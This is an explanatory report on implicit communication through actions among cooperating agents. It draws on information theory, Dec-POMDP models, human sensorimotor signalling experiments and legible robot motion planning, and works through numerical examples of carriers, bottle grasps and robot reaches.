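# Implicit communication through actions and observed behaviour in cooperative agents

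## What it means to communicate through actions

Implicit communication means passing information through actions that also serve a task, without a dedicated channel for messages. People do this whenever they work side by side without talking. An explicit message, such as a spoken "go left" or a data packet sent from one robot to another, uses a dedicated channel and has no direct effect on the task. Researchers in psychology, robotics and machine learning study how implicit information arises, how an observer decodes it and how useful it is, both between people and between artificial agents that share a goal.

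Suppose two people are carrying a table down a cluttered hall without speaking. An obstacle blocks one side of their path, and it is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The front carrier can see it, but the rear carrier can see only the tabletop and her back. She drifts towards the free side 90% of the time, and in the remaining 10% a stumble or a bad grip takes her the other way. If the rear carrier feels a drift to the left, he should be 90% sure that the left side is free.

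### What one drift reveals

The position of the obstacle is private information: one agent observes it and its partner does not. The front carrier's *policy* is the rule by which she chooses an action from what she has observed, here "drift to the free side with probability 0.9". The rear carrier's *belief* is his probability distribution over what he cannot observe. It starts at one half for each side, and if he knows her policy, Bayes' rule turns a leftward drift into a new belief:

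P(left free | drift left) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

*Entropy* puts a number on uncertainty. For a variable X it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), and it is largest when the probability spreads evenly over the possibilities. Two equally likely sides give exactly 1 bit. A belief of 0.9 against 0.1 gives about 0.47 bits, usually written H(0.9). The *mutual information* between the free side X and the drift D is the average drop from one to the other:

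I(X; D) = H(X) − H(X | D) = 1 − H(0.9) ≈ 0.53 bits

One drift removes a little over half of the rear carrier's uncertainty. He would gain the full bit if she never slipped, and nothing if she drifted at random.

The word "average" in that definition matters. Suppose the left is easier to steer towards, so that she always goes left when the left is free but goes right only half the time when the right is free. A drift to the right now shows for certain that the right is free, while a drift to the left gives odds of only two to one that the left is free. Weighted by how often each drift occurs, the gain is about 0.31 bits, less than before, even though a rightward drift is now more informative than any movement under the original policy.

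Mutual information also does not measure whether the observer decodes correctly. A carrier who drifted to the free side only 10% of the time would yield the same 0.53 bits, because her movement would depend just as strongly on what she sees. A partner who knew her habit would steer against the drift, but one who assumed an ordinary carrier would be 90% confident and wrong nine times in ten. The 0.53 bits are the most the rear carrier can learn about the obstacle from the drift, and he learns that much only if he has a correct model of the person in front of him.

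### The cooperative decision model

The standard formal model for a team of this kind is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Several agents act at the same time, each sees only part of the situation, the way the world changes depends on all their actions, and the team receives a single reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the model as a tuple of nine components, which can be written ⟨N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, K, γ⟩.

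| Component | Meaning | For the two carriers |
|---|---|---|
| N | the set of agents | front carrier and rear carrier |
| S | the states of the world, with a starting distribution | where the table is and which side is free; half the starting probability on each side |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | step left, step right, step ahead, wait |
| T(s, a, s′) | the probability that joint action a turns state s into s′ | how the table moves when both of them step |
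| R(s, a) | the reward for the whole team | a gain for getting through, a loss for each collision |
| Ωᵢ | the observations agent i can receive | her view of the hall; his view of her back and the pull of the table |
| O(a, s′, o) | the probability of joint observation o once a has led to s′ | how reliably he notices a drift |
| K | the horizon, the number of steps before the end | the length of the hall |
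| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which weights later rewards | how much a delay costs them |

A solution is a joint policy, meaning one local policy for each agent. A local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each possible next action, given the agent's own history hᵢ of actions and observations. The probability of a joint action is the product of the local ones. This product form creates the communication problem, because no term in the rear carrier's policy depends directly on what the front carrier sees. Her knowledge can affect his steps only through his observations. He may notice her step itself or the state it leaves behind, such as a table that now sits at an angle. He also has to remember what he noticed. Some researchers use policies that react only to the latest observation, and Amato warns that these can be arbitrarily worse than policies with a memory.

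The difficulty disappears at two extremes. If both carriers could see the whole hall, neither would have anything to tell the other. If they could exchange messages instantly, without penalty or noise, the best plan would be to share every observation at every step, and the problem would reduce to one that a single central controller could solve. Between these extremes, finding the best joint policy for a finite Dec-POMDP takes, in the worst case, time that grows roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the problem, compared with polynomial time when every agent can see everything.

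The Dec-POMDP tuple contains no messages. Amato points out that the model already allows implicit communication, since one agent's actions can provide information that others pick up through their observations, and that explicit methods add separate communication actions. An extended model, the Dec-POMDP-Com, includes a set of messages and a penalty for sending each one. A modeller can turn this back into a plain Dec-POMDP by including the messages in the sets of actions and observations and the penalties in the reward. The mathematics therefore does not require a distinction between acting and messaging. The distinction used here depends on effects. A step to the left moves the table, while saying "left" does not, even if the speaker incurs a penalty for saying it. Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if it affects neither the state nor the reward.

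### Effects and choices

An action can inform an observer in two ways, for which the literature has no settled names. Here, *grounded information* is what an action reveals through its effects or literal content, whatever the actor's reasons. *Conventional information* is what an observer infers from the actor's choice of that action over others.

A planning problem in *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (2017) is a clear example of the grounded kind. Agent 1 holds a letter for agent 3 but can pass it only to agent 2. Agents 2 and 3 do not know which of them is the addressee, and only an agent who receives the letter can read the name on the envelope. Once agent 1 hands the letter over, agent 2 reads the name and can work out the rest of the plan alone. This works regardless of why agent 1 handed over the letter or whether agent 2 has any theory of how agent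 1 behaves.

Agent 3 sees the same hand-over but learns nothing about the addressee, because agent 1 had nobody else to give the letter to. If agent 1 could also have reached agent 3 directly, agent 3 could conclude from the hand-over that the letter is probably not for him. The hand-over has the same physical effects in both cases, but in the second, agent 3 also learns from the option agent 1 didn't take. This inference holds only if agent 1 delivers letters by the shortest route.

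The 0.53 bits in the hall are of this conventional kind. The rear carrier feels through his hands that the table has moved left, and this information is grounded. He infers that the left is *free* from the front carrier's having gone that way, assuming that sensible people avoid obstacles. The label "conventional" can mislead slightly, since the two of them never agreed on anything. A *convention* in the strict sense is a shared rule that gives an action a meaning its effects alone would not give it. The carriers would have one if they had agreed beforehand that a short pause means "obstacle on the left". Players of the card game Hanabi rely heavily on such rules. The risk of conventional information is that an observer with the wrong model of the actor, or the wrong rule, ends up confidently mistaken, as in the example of the perverse carrier.

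### Signals and cues

Signals and cues differ in how the behaviour came about. A *signal* is behaviour that someone or something has shaped to inform an observer. A *cue* is behaviour that informs an observer but was not shaped for that purpose.

*Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) explains mutual information with an example of three people and their umbrellas, which also applies to cues. Alice always checks a perfectly reliable weather station before leaving, so whether she carries an umbrella reveals exactly whether it will rain. Bob guesses from the clouds, so his choice reveals some information about the rain. Charlie does not mind getting wet, so his choice reveals none. Alice's umbrella is as informative about the rain as any message could be, although she carries it only to stay dry.

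*Space-time mapping relationships in sensorimotor communication during asymmetric joint action* describes an example of a signal, in which a footballer alters his kick so that teammates can tell which way play is about to go. The kick itself is instrumental, while the exaggerated deviation in its path is communicative. A single movement can therefore have both parts, but only the communicative part depends on there being someone to inform.

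Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, build a formal theory on this idea. They define signalling as intentionally modifying one's own behaviour to convey information to another person. For example, one of two people carrying a table pushes it in a certain direction to show where and when he means to put it down. The signaller accepts some disadvantage, perhaps extra effort or an awkward posture, because the joint task goes better when the partner understands. They add that communication in such settings is valuable because it helps achieve the task, not as an end in itself. On that view, 0.53 bits of information about the obstacle are useful only if the rear carrier can still change his step.

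The number of bits a movement carries does not show whether it was made for a partner's benefit. Suppose the front carrier starts her drift early and leans into it to help her partner, so that she goes the wrong way only 3% of the time. The mutual information rises to about 0.81 bits, but a carrier with better balance who gave her partner no thought would produce the same figure. The two carriers would differ if the person behind had his eyes shut and could feel nothing through the table, or if he already knew where the obstacle was. The first carrier should then stop leaning early, while the second would stay just as well balanced.

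### Competing uses of the word "implicit"

Authors disagree about what makes communication implicit, and the disagreement runs deep enough that the same behaviour can fall on opposite sides.

*Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork* (Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes explicit from implicit communication by the sender's intention. In explicit communication, the sender aims to share specific information. Implicit communication conveys information that is inherent in behaviour "but which is not deliberately communicated". The distinction does not depend on whether words are used. A robot communicates explicitly when it nods in answer to a question or points at an object to share information about it, and implicitly when a person reads its gaze to find out what currently interests it.

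Their own robot, Leonardo, shows why this criterion is hard to apply to machines. In the condition with implicit cues, it looked at whatever a person pointed to and made a gesture of confusion when its speech recognition failed. The researchers list the purpose of that gesture as communicating a problem to the human. Somebody deliberately arranged for the information to reach the person, but the definition leaves open whether the robot did this or only its designers.

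Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, raise a general form of this problem. They identify intent as the key difference between the two terms, but object that applying it to artificial agents means ascribing human-like mental states to them. They instead study *implicit signals*, which an agent gives off through its physical position. In their test case, two pursuers chase a faster evader. With implicit signals alone, a pursuer observes its own position, its partner's and the evader's, then chooses a heading. With explicit communication, it also receives a message that its partner chose to send at the previous step. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compares the rival definitions and also points out that the positional one needs no claim about deliberation. The positional definition conflicts with the vocabulary of signals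 and cues above, because a pursuer's position may inform its partner even if nothing shaped it to do so.

Sokota and colleagues treat implicit communication as using the same actions both to control something and to convey information. They study games in which a sender privately receives a message, then performs an unrelated control task, such as playing the video game Pong, while encoding the message in its moves. A receiver looks at the record of play and guesses the message. The team's reward depends on both the task score and whether the guess is correct, so informing the receiver is one of the sender's two goals.

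By the 2005 definition, that sender communicates explicitly, because it acts in order to convey something specific. Grupen and colleagues would presumably agree, because they class learned gestures and communication through the action space as non-verbal *explicit* communication. Sokota and colleagues treat the same behaviour as the model case of implicit communication. A reader who assumes that these papers use the terms in the same way will misread at least one of them.

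*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026), a survey of 29 publications, uses a looser criterion. It counts communication as implicit when agents coordinate without a dedicated channel, whether they embed information in their actions or leave it in the environment, as ants do with pheromones. This report uses the broad sense from here on because it is more useful for comparing people, robots and learning agents. Implicit communication therefore covers any information conveyed through actions that also serve the task, whether or not the agent intends to inform. The unthinking drift and the exaggerated one both count, but a nod does not, because it advances the task only by informing the other person. Leonardo's gaze is a borderline case. A separate downward-facing camera system located the buttons the robot had to press, so turning its eyes towards one seems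 to have done little for the task beyond informing the person across from it.

The broad sense does not require intent, but intent still matters when an observer interprets behaviour. Wittner notes that agents must learn to distinguish signals that others placed on purpose from states that arise in the ordinary course of the task. A rear carrier who mistakes a stumble for a deliberate signal will steer the table into the obstacle. Intent also matters for predicting what happens when circumstances change. A cue persists as long as the task requires the behaviour that produces it, while a signal should weaken once the partner knows enough. A signal can also be used to mislead an observer whose interests differ, as a feint is in football.

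None of this requires knowing what goes on in the actor's mind. For a learning agent, one can ask whether its training rewarded it for informing the observer, and whether its behaviour changes when the observer cannot see. Pezzulo and colleagues similarly call human signalling intentional because people adapt it to their partner's uncertainty and weigh its costs against its benefits, though they need not do so consciously.

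## How people signal to each other through movement

Psychologists use the term *sensorimotor communication* for signals that people build into movements they would make anyway. A person grasping a cup or carrying a table, for example, alters the height, speed, grip or timing of the movement so that a partner can distinguish it from other movements she might make. This is useful when speech is too slow, as in team sport, or not an option, as during a concert.

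### Grasping a bottle together

In a 2013 experiment by Lucia Sacheli and her colleagues, pairs had to grasp a bottle-shaped object at the same moment, either at its narrow top or at its wide base. In one condition, only one partner, the leader, knew which part to grasp. As Dockendorff (2024) explains in *Sensorimotor communication in joint action*, the top calls for a precision grip and a higher reach, and the base for a whole-hand grip and a lower one. Leaders exaggerated both differences. Compared with baseline reaches that required no signalling, their hands travelled significantly higher on the way to the top and significantly lower on the way to the base.

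A hand normally travels higher when reaching for a high place than for a low one. The leader only exaggerated this difference, which the follower knew from his own reaching, so the follower did not have to learn a code. Dockendorff therefore calls such a mapping *iconic*. The information is conventional in the sense defined earlier, although the rule behind it comes from everyday movement.

### The 2013 signalling model

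Pezzulo and colleagues describe the observer's side of this as an inference over candidate actions. Each candidate has an internal model, which is a probability distribution over where the hand will be at each moment. The observer applies Bayes' rule to the path so far, as the rear carrier did to the drift:

P(top | path) ∝ P(path | top) × P(top)

The two people must therefore have similar internal models. Engineers have since built robot motion planners on the same inference.

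An ordinary reach can leave the follower unsure of its target. As an invented example, suppose that halfway through the movement, a hand reaching for the top averages 1 cm above the midline between the two paths, and one reaching for the base averages 1 cm below it, each with a standard deviation of 2 cm. A follower with no prior expectation who sees the hand at +1 cm can be only 62% confident that it is going to the top. At +3 cm, the follower can be 82% confident, even without knowing that the leader is exaggerating, because a reach for the base is less likely than a reach for the top to bring the hand that high.

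The leader's task is to produce paths that still belong to her chosen action but would be unlikely under the other one. Pezzulo and colleagues call this *dissimilation*, and they implement it by rejection sampling. The model draws a position from the ordinary distribution for the chosen action, then discards it with a probability that grows with how typical the position is of a competing action. With one competitor the result amounts to:

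p_signal(x) ∝ p_top(x) × [1 − w × p_base(x) / max p_base]

The weight w sets the amount of signalling, and w = 0 produces the ordinary reach. With w = 1 and the numbers above, the rule discards every sample at −1 cm, where a base reach is most likely, and keeps 39% of samples at +1 cm and 86% at +3 cm. The remaining paths therefore run higher, but only through places a top reach could go.

The leader chooses the weight by balancing the burden of signalling against its benefit. The model measures the burden by how far the signalling distribution departs from the ordinary one, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence stands in for muscular effort, awkward posture and the mental work of planning an unfamiliar movement. To assess the benefit, the leader simulates the follower's inference, estimates the probability the follower would assign to the correct action, and compares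 it with the threshold at which the follower would recognise that action.

For simplicity, the table assumes that the leader adds a fixed height to her whole reach without changing its spread. The KL divergence is then the added height squared, divided by twice the variance. The table gives confidence for a hand at its average height.

| Height added | Confidence of an undecided follower | Confidence of a follower already 95% sure | KL cost |
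|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 62% | 97% | 0 |
| 2 cm | 82% | 99% | 0.5 |
| 4 cm | 92% | over 99% | 2 |
| 6 cm | 97% | over 99% | 4.5 |

When the follower is undecided, the first 2 cm of exaggeration raise the follower's confidence by 20 percentage points. The next 2 cm add half as much confidence and take three times the effort, so a moderate exaggeration is usually the best choice. If the follower is already 95% sure, the first 2 cm add only about 2 points for the same effort, and the leader should reach normally unless a mistake would be very serious. The model explains both why leaders start signalling and why they stop by how much the pair would gain from one more centimetre of exaggeration.

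### How well the model fits people

Pezzulo and colleagues simulated two actions whose paths overlap heavily at first. The signalling path moved away from the ordinary one early, when the actions were hard to tell apart, and rejoined it near the end. A simulated observer recognised the action sooner from the signalling path. They then trained the model on the baseline reaches from the bottle experiment and tried to reproduce the leaders' paths. The error was close to zero when the model included signalling and clearly higher when it did not. The best fit came from signalling weights that changed during the reach.

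This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A weight that can change at every time step gives the model a lot of freedom, and the plotted errors cover only a stretch just past the middle of the movement. The changing weights also have two possible explanations, which Pezzulo and colleagues mention but leave to later work. Leaders may have stopped signalling because they saw the follower head confidently for the right place, or because a late deviation risks missing the bottle. Pezzulo and colleagues also concede that the model treats cost as proportional to deviation, ignores the mechanics of muscles and joints, and requires calculations that the brain may not be able to do in practice.

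Studies of how leaders respond as their partners' knowledge changes give better support for the claim about certainty. Pezzulo and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which the informed partner altered her movements and stopped doing so once the other's uncertainty had fallen. In a 2026 review, *Understanding how movement signals shape early social coordination and learning*, Sacheli, Dockendorff and colleagues cite a follow-up to the bottle experiment in which leaders signalled more or less depending on how well the pair had done so far. They also note, as an exception, that people sometimes carry on signalling when it is no longer necessary, apparently to keep their communication system working. The simple trade-off for a single movement does not explain this, though a version that valued future rounds might.

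Adding a third action makes the leader's problem harder. In a simulation with targets on the left, in the centre and on the right, the best deviation for the same reach depended on which of the other two targets the observer was considering. A leader who guesses this wrong will stop signalling too early. In the model, she must therefore estimate the observer's belief, including which options he takes seriously. Pezzulo and colleagues presented this as an untested prediction.

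### When the partner cannot see

If leaders move for their partners' benefit, they should adapt to what the partner can perceive. In *Strategic communication and behavioral coupling in asymmetric joint action*, Vesper and Richardson (2014) asked pairs to tap a series of targets in synchrony without speaking. Only the leader knew where the next target was. Leaders raised their arms higher than necessary, by an amount that depended on the distance to the target. This helped followers pick the right target, and the pairs coordinated better. Sacheli and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people tailor such changes to what their partner can see.

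Leaders cannot use the height of their movements to signal to a partner who cannot see them. Vesper (2016) asked whether leaders would use duration instead, and according to Dockendorff they did, consistently taking longer to reach far targets than near ones. This mapping is also iconic, since moving a greater distance normally takes more time.

An iconic signal is hard for an observer to recognise, however, because a leader who ignored her partner would also take longer to reach a far target. To tell signalling from ordinary movement, a researcher needs to know how the same person moves when she has nobody to inform. The bottle experiment included baseline reaches for this purpose, and *Space-time mapping relationships in sensorimotor communication during asymmetric joint action* added a single-person baseline to its distance and orientation tasks, with 65 participants.

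When both partners know the target and only the timing is in doubt, people may steady their timing instead of exaggerating their movements. In a 2016 experiment by Vesper and others, which the 2026 review describes, two adults had to touch a target at the same moment from different starting positions. When they could only hear each other arrive, they made their own timing less variable, and this was associated with better coordination. A steady rhythm let each partner predict the other, while exaggeration would have served little purpose because neither had a target to disclose.

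According to *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing*, expert pianists playing duets lifted their fingers higher when experimenters restricted the sound they shared. This visible movement replaced the lost auditory information and kept the players precisely in time.

Observers can also predict what someone will do after the current movement. In Dockendorff's experiments, they used changes in speed to predict a later goal, such as handing over a cup after reaching for it. They could often do this after seeing only the first of two movements.

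### Games in which pairs invent their own signals

When one person reaches for a bottle, both partners can draw on shared expectations about bodies. Tacit communication games remove most of that shared knowledge by letting players communicate only by moving a token on a virtual board. Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2009) used such a board to study whether people adapt to their audience. Sacheli and colleagues report that adults changed the timing of their moves to convey a goal location, and changed it more when they believed their partner was a child. The partner was always an adult, so the belief must have made the difference.

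*Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication* (Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie, 2009) describes an embodied communication game in which two players each move a figure around a small box of coloured squares on a computer screen. Each player can see the other's figure move but can't see the colours of the other's box. They score if they finish on the same colour. As Scott-Phillips explained in *The Psychologist*, nothing in the game marks any behaviour as communicative in advance. A player therefore has to convey which colour she means and also show that her movements mean anything at all. He calls the second task signalling signalhood. He compares this to a person who tilts an empty coffee cup in a way that shows he wants a refill and that he is asking for one.

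Pairs can solve this by first settling on a default colour. Once one partner expects red, the other can make an odd detour or move back and forth to signal that red is not available this time. The pair has then turned movements they first used only for travel into a convention.

*The evolution of communication* treats this game as an exception to a general pattern. Theory predicts that communication should emerge only after one side has begun to read a cue or manipulate the other's reactions, and cases from animals and evolved robots fit this prediction. In the game, people communicate without either starting point. The exception may be narrower than it appears, because a player's habit of going to red gives the partner a cue to read before anyone has sent a message. But people can create that habit deliberately within a single session.

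### Must a signal depart from efficient movement?

Researchers in this field would all agree that the leaders in the bottle experiment communicate, but they disagree about whether movements that inform a partner without being any less efficient also count as communication.

*The body talks* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and colleagues, 2019) defines sensorimotor communication as a movement that combines a practical action with a communicative one. The framework distinguishes this from mere information transfer, which covers the cues described earlier. A person who pushes a table partly to show the other carrier where he wants it is communicating in this sense, even if the push is also the easiest way to move the table. So is someone who hands over a glass of wine with deliberate politeness.

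In *Deviations from optimality should be an integral part of a working definition*, a comment on the framework, Dockendorff, Sebanz and Knoblich (2019) called for a stricter criterion based on departures from the most efficient movement. Dockendorff argues in a thesis that practical actions become easier to predict and tell apart when they systematically depart from their most efficient form, and that this departure adds a communicative function. The criterion suits experimenters, who can measure a departure but not an intention, and a partner can use it too. Pezzulo and colleagues had themselves suggested in 2013 that an observer might recognise communicative intent by noticing that a movement fits the signalling distribution better than the ordinary one.

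In *The future of sensorimotor communication research*, Pezzulo, Donnarumma and colleagues (2019) replied to the comments on the framework. The framework itself suggests an answer to this comment: a movement is communicative because of its purpose, and it need not be less efficient to serve that purpose. Suppose the person carrying the front of a table can take either of two equally short routes and, to inform her partner, picks the one he will find easier to read. Her movement is communicative, but she loses no efficiency. It is also unclear whose efficiency should count. An exaggerated reach is inefficient for the leader alone, but under the 2013 model it is the best movement for the pair.

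These cases seem like good reasons not to make deviation part of the definition. Deviation is still very valuable as evidence, because a definition based only on purpose is difficult to apply. According to the 2019 framework, few studies control for whether a given behaviour is communicative at all. But deviation is not conclusive by itself, since a person with a sore shoulder also reaches in an unusual way. The earlier test of whether the behaviour changes with what the partner can see or already knows is more convincing. The 2026 review, which Dockendorff co-wrote, stays closer to the stricter view and calls deviation from typical movement a core feature of signalling.

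### Adults and infants

Sacheli and colleagues found no study that had directly examined whether adults change their movements to coordinate with infants. Such signalling might be expected to be common, because an adult who feeds or dresses a baby, much like the leader in these experiments, knows what comes next but cannot explain it to the baby in words.

Researchers have studied *motionese*, the way adults move when they show infants how something works. Adults repeat themselves, come closer and alter the size and speed of their movements. Motionese overlaps with signalling, but the two have different aims. In one experiment, adults playing a virtual xylophone made larger movements both to teach a sequence and to synchronise with a partner, but they slowed down only to synchronise. Other people could tell the player's aim from animations of the movements.

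The review proposes that both forms combine surprise, which attracts attention and distinguishes one option from another, with predictability, which helps the partner time a response. The evidence for surprise comes mainly from studies of teaching. In a brain-recording (EEG) study, 15-month-olds watched someone stack rings with normal movements, consistently high ones, or a mixture of both. The mixture produced the strongest response in a brain rhythm associated with attention, and infants with a stronger response later learned the action better.

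That result may not carry over to coordination. Adults who signal to each other exaggerate their movements and keep them consistent, which resembles the consistently high condition more than the mixture. The review's sense of surprise is also less specific than dissimilation, because a movement can be surprising without pointing away from the alternative the partner has in mind.

Sacheli and colleagues derive testable predictions from their proposal. They expect adults to move more predictably with an infant when a task demands precise timing, and to exaggerate their movements more when the infant has to tell one target from another. They also expect adults to signal less as a routine becomes familiar. If infants detect these changes, they should anticipate the adult's movements more accurately and respond more appropriately.

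## Robot motion planned so that an observer can read its goal

When a robot arm reaches for one of two neighbouring cups, a person watching may not be able to tell which one it is reaching for, just as with an ordinary human reach. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties of such a movement in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. The movement is *predictable* if it matches what an observer would expect if she knew the goal, and *legible* if she can infer the goal quickly and confidently from the first part of the movement.

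Experiments have confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict. A person who knows that the robot is going for the right-hand cup expects a straight reach, but someone who doesn't know can work out the goal sooner if the reach swings out to the right. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) points out that ordinary motion planners already produce predictable motion because they look for short, efficient paths. Legible motion usually needs a separate planner.

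### From a partial path to a goal

The planner needs a model of the observer. Dragan and her colleagues assume that she expects the robot to be approximately efficient. Let C[ξ] be the cost of a trajectory ξ, such as its length or the effort it takes. The observer then expects a trajectory to goal G with probability

P(ξ | G) ∝ exp(−C[ξ])

so each extra unit of cost makes a path less likely by a factor of about 2.7. Now suppose the hand started at S and has reached Q. To judge how well its path fits G, the observer compares the cheapest trip to G that begins with this path with the cheapest trip of all:

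P(path so far | G) ≈ exp(−C[path so far] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

Here V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of finishing the trip from Q, and V_G(S) is the lowest possible cost of the whole trip. Bayes' rule multiplies this likelihood by the prior P(G) and divides by the total over all candidate goals. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels:

P(G | path so far) = P(G) exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) / Σ_G′ P(G′) exp(V_G′(S) − V_G′(Q))

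The exponent V_G(S) − V_G(Q) measures progress as how much less effort it takes to reach G from Q than from S. The observer favours whichever goal the hand has made most progress towards, regardless of how it got to Q. The 2013 model of human signalling has the same Bayesian structure, but its likelihoods come from the typical hand positions for each action.

### The score and the planner

The legibility score is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G_R, over the whole movement:

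Legibility[ξ] = ∫ P(G_R | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is usually T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. It is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end, when the robot has arrived and inferring its goal is no longer useful. A score of 1 would mean that the observer was certain of the right goal throughout.

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, turned this score into a planner. It stores the trajectory as a list of waypoints, starts from the most predictable one, and improves it step by step:

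ξ_new = ξ_old + (1/η) M⁻¹ ∇Legibility

The gradient ∇Legibility gives the direction to move each waypoint to raise the score. The step size is η, and the matrix M spreads a change at one waypoint smoothly over the others. The cost is half the integral of squared speed, which is lowest for a straight line at constant speed.

The planner keeps the path's total cost, C[ξ], at or below a limit β. Once the path reaches the limit, the planner removes the part of each step that would change the cost and corrects any overshoot, so the path can still change shape without exceeding the limit. This method can stop at a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall, and a different starting path may lead to a different result.

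### A reach for one of two cups

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left of the centre line and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot's goal is the right-hand cup, and the observer initially thinks both cups are equally likely to be the goal. Let the cost be 0.2 units per centimetre of path instead of squared speed.

Halfway through a straight reach, the hand is 20 cm forward and 5 cm to the right. It is then 20.6 cm from the right cup and 25.0 cm from the left one. Both cups were equally far from the start, so only these remaining distances matter:

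P(right | straight) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 × (25.0 − 20.6))) ≈ 0.71

If the hand instead swings out to 10 cm right of centre by the halfway point, the distances are 20.0 cm and 28.3 cm:

P(right | exaggerated) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 × (28.3 − 20.0))) ≈ 0.84

The exaggerated path is only 1.1 cm longer. This extra length is its *signalling cost*, the task performance the robot gives up to be more informative. The table continues the example with wider swings. Each path has two straight segments that meet at the halfway point. The score is a weighted average of the observer's confidence after a quarter, a half and three quarters of the movement, with weights of 3, 2 and 1.

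| Position at halfway | Extra path | P(right) at halfway | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm right (straight) | 0 cm | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 10 cm right | 1.1 cm | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 15 cm right | 4.4 cm | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 20 cm right | 9.4 cm | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The first 1.1 cm of exaggeration raises the score by 0.09, and the last 5 cm raise it by 0.04, so only a small exaggeration is worthwhile, as with human leaders. Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2018), in *Sensorimotor Communication for Humans and Robots*, propose the same kind of cost-benefit balance for humans and robots.

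These numbers depend heavily on the assumed observer. If she expects efficiency much less strictly, at 0.05 units per centimetre, her confidence at halfway is 0.55 for the straight reach and 0.60 for the first exaggerated one. A robot that assumed the stricter observer would overestimate how clear its goal was to her, since she would still be close to guessing. She might also have a different idea of what is efficient. According to Dragan and Srinivasa, people expect a simple point robot to head straight for its goal, but it is not known what they expect of an arm with seven joints. Observers can also differ on what counts as efficient robot motion. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning the cost function from movements that the observer demonstrates, or letting people get used to the robot's way of moving.

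### When exaggeration stops looking purposeful

The score in the table keeps rising as the path gets worse, and Dragan and Srinivasa proved that this can continue without limit. With two goals and their squared-speed cost, the gradient always points away from the wrong goal, so an unconstrained planner keeps pushing the path outwards.

The reason is that the cost of the path so far cancels out, so a wild detour to Q gives the same goal probabilities as a direct route to Q. The probabilities must also add up to 1 over the listed goals, so the modelled observer can never conclude that the robot has broken down or is heading somewhere else. A real observer could reach either conclusion, and would have good evidence for it in the wasted effort.

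Dragan and Srinivasa tested this with slow videos of a simple point robot moving towards one of two goals. They recruited 320 people online and asked each to stop the video once confident of the goal. Earlier correct answers scored higher. Each participant saw either the predictable path or one planned with a cost limit β between 10 and 320. In the 297 usable responses, every path with β of at least 20 scored significantly better than the predictable one. The average score peaked at β = 40 and, contrary to their prediction, did not fall significantly at higher values.

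The average concealed a problem, however. At the highest limits, people either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the path confused them. In a follow-up, 90 participants saw only the first half. They were more confident at β = 40 than at 0 or 320, and at 320 they believed much more strongly that the robot was going for neither goal. (The paper prints p = 0.45 for the confidence result at β = 40, which is presumably a misprint, since it does not fit the reported t statistic of 2.43.)

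Dragan and Srinivasa call the set of paths within the limit a *trust region*, because the observer model is reliable only there. The limit keeps the planner away from paths that the model handles badly, but does not correct the model. Finding the best limit also requires tests with people, and the value of 40 applies only to that scene and its units.

### More goals and more objects

A third cup between the two in the example would be hard to signal. If the robot swings to either side, it makes an outer cup look more likely, so the most legible path to the middle cup is the straight one. Halfway along that path, the observer would be only 39% sure of the middle cup, up from 33% at the start. Dragan and Srinivasa found the same pattern in their three-goal scene and concluded that the complexity of a scene limits how legible any motion in it can be.

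People expect a robot to keep clear of obstacles, so the cost has to include a penalty for getting close to them. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the planner moved the path nearer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because this made it clearer which of the two goals the robot was heading for. That path may be correct under the score, but someone standing beside the robot could reasonably take it for a mistake. Obstacles also make V_G harder to compute, since it no longer has a simple formula.

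*Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024) tested how legible robot motion is on a crowded table. Forty participants watched real Baxter robots reach for objects and ranked their guesses about the target partway through each reach. One planner, from earlier work by Bodden and colleagues, had performed best in a survey of ten legibility methods. The other, a new planner, used virtual forces to pull the hand towards its target and push it away from other objects. The two did about equally well with five objects in a row, but the new planner was significantly more legible with 20 objects. The planners' performance also differed significantly between the two settings. Most earlier studies had used a handful of well-spaced objects, so their results provide little evidence about legibility on a cluttered workbench.

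### What the observer can see

The original score assumes that the observer always sees the robot's exact position. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa instead project the path onto the observer's field of vision, as a camera would, and compute the score from that projection. To someone sitting beside the robot, a swing to the right is barely visible, but the farther of two bottles appears higher, so their planner exaggerates the motion upwards. In a test with a simulated arm, participants identified the goal correctly 44% of the time with this method and 20% of the time with the original. Even 44% is low, and the researchers suggest adding head and torso movements.

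In their simpler test with a point robot, several participants thought the robot was changing its mind when it came back down towards its goal after exaggerating its motion upwards. A planner that exaggerates early has to undo the exaggeration later, and observers can read the return as a signal too.

If an object hides part of the path from the observer, exaggerating the motion there has no effect, so the planner exaggerates only the visible parts. In a test with a small gap in the hidden region, it sent the robot through the gap, and participants found this path more legible than one planned without considering occlusion.

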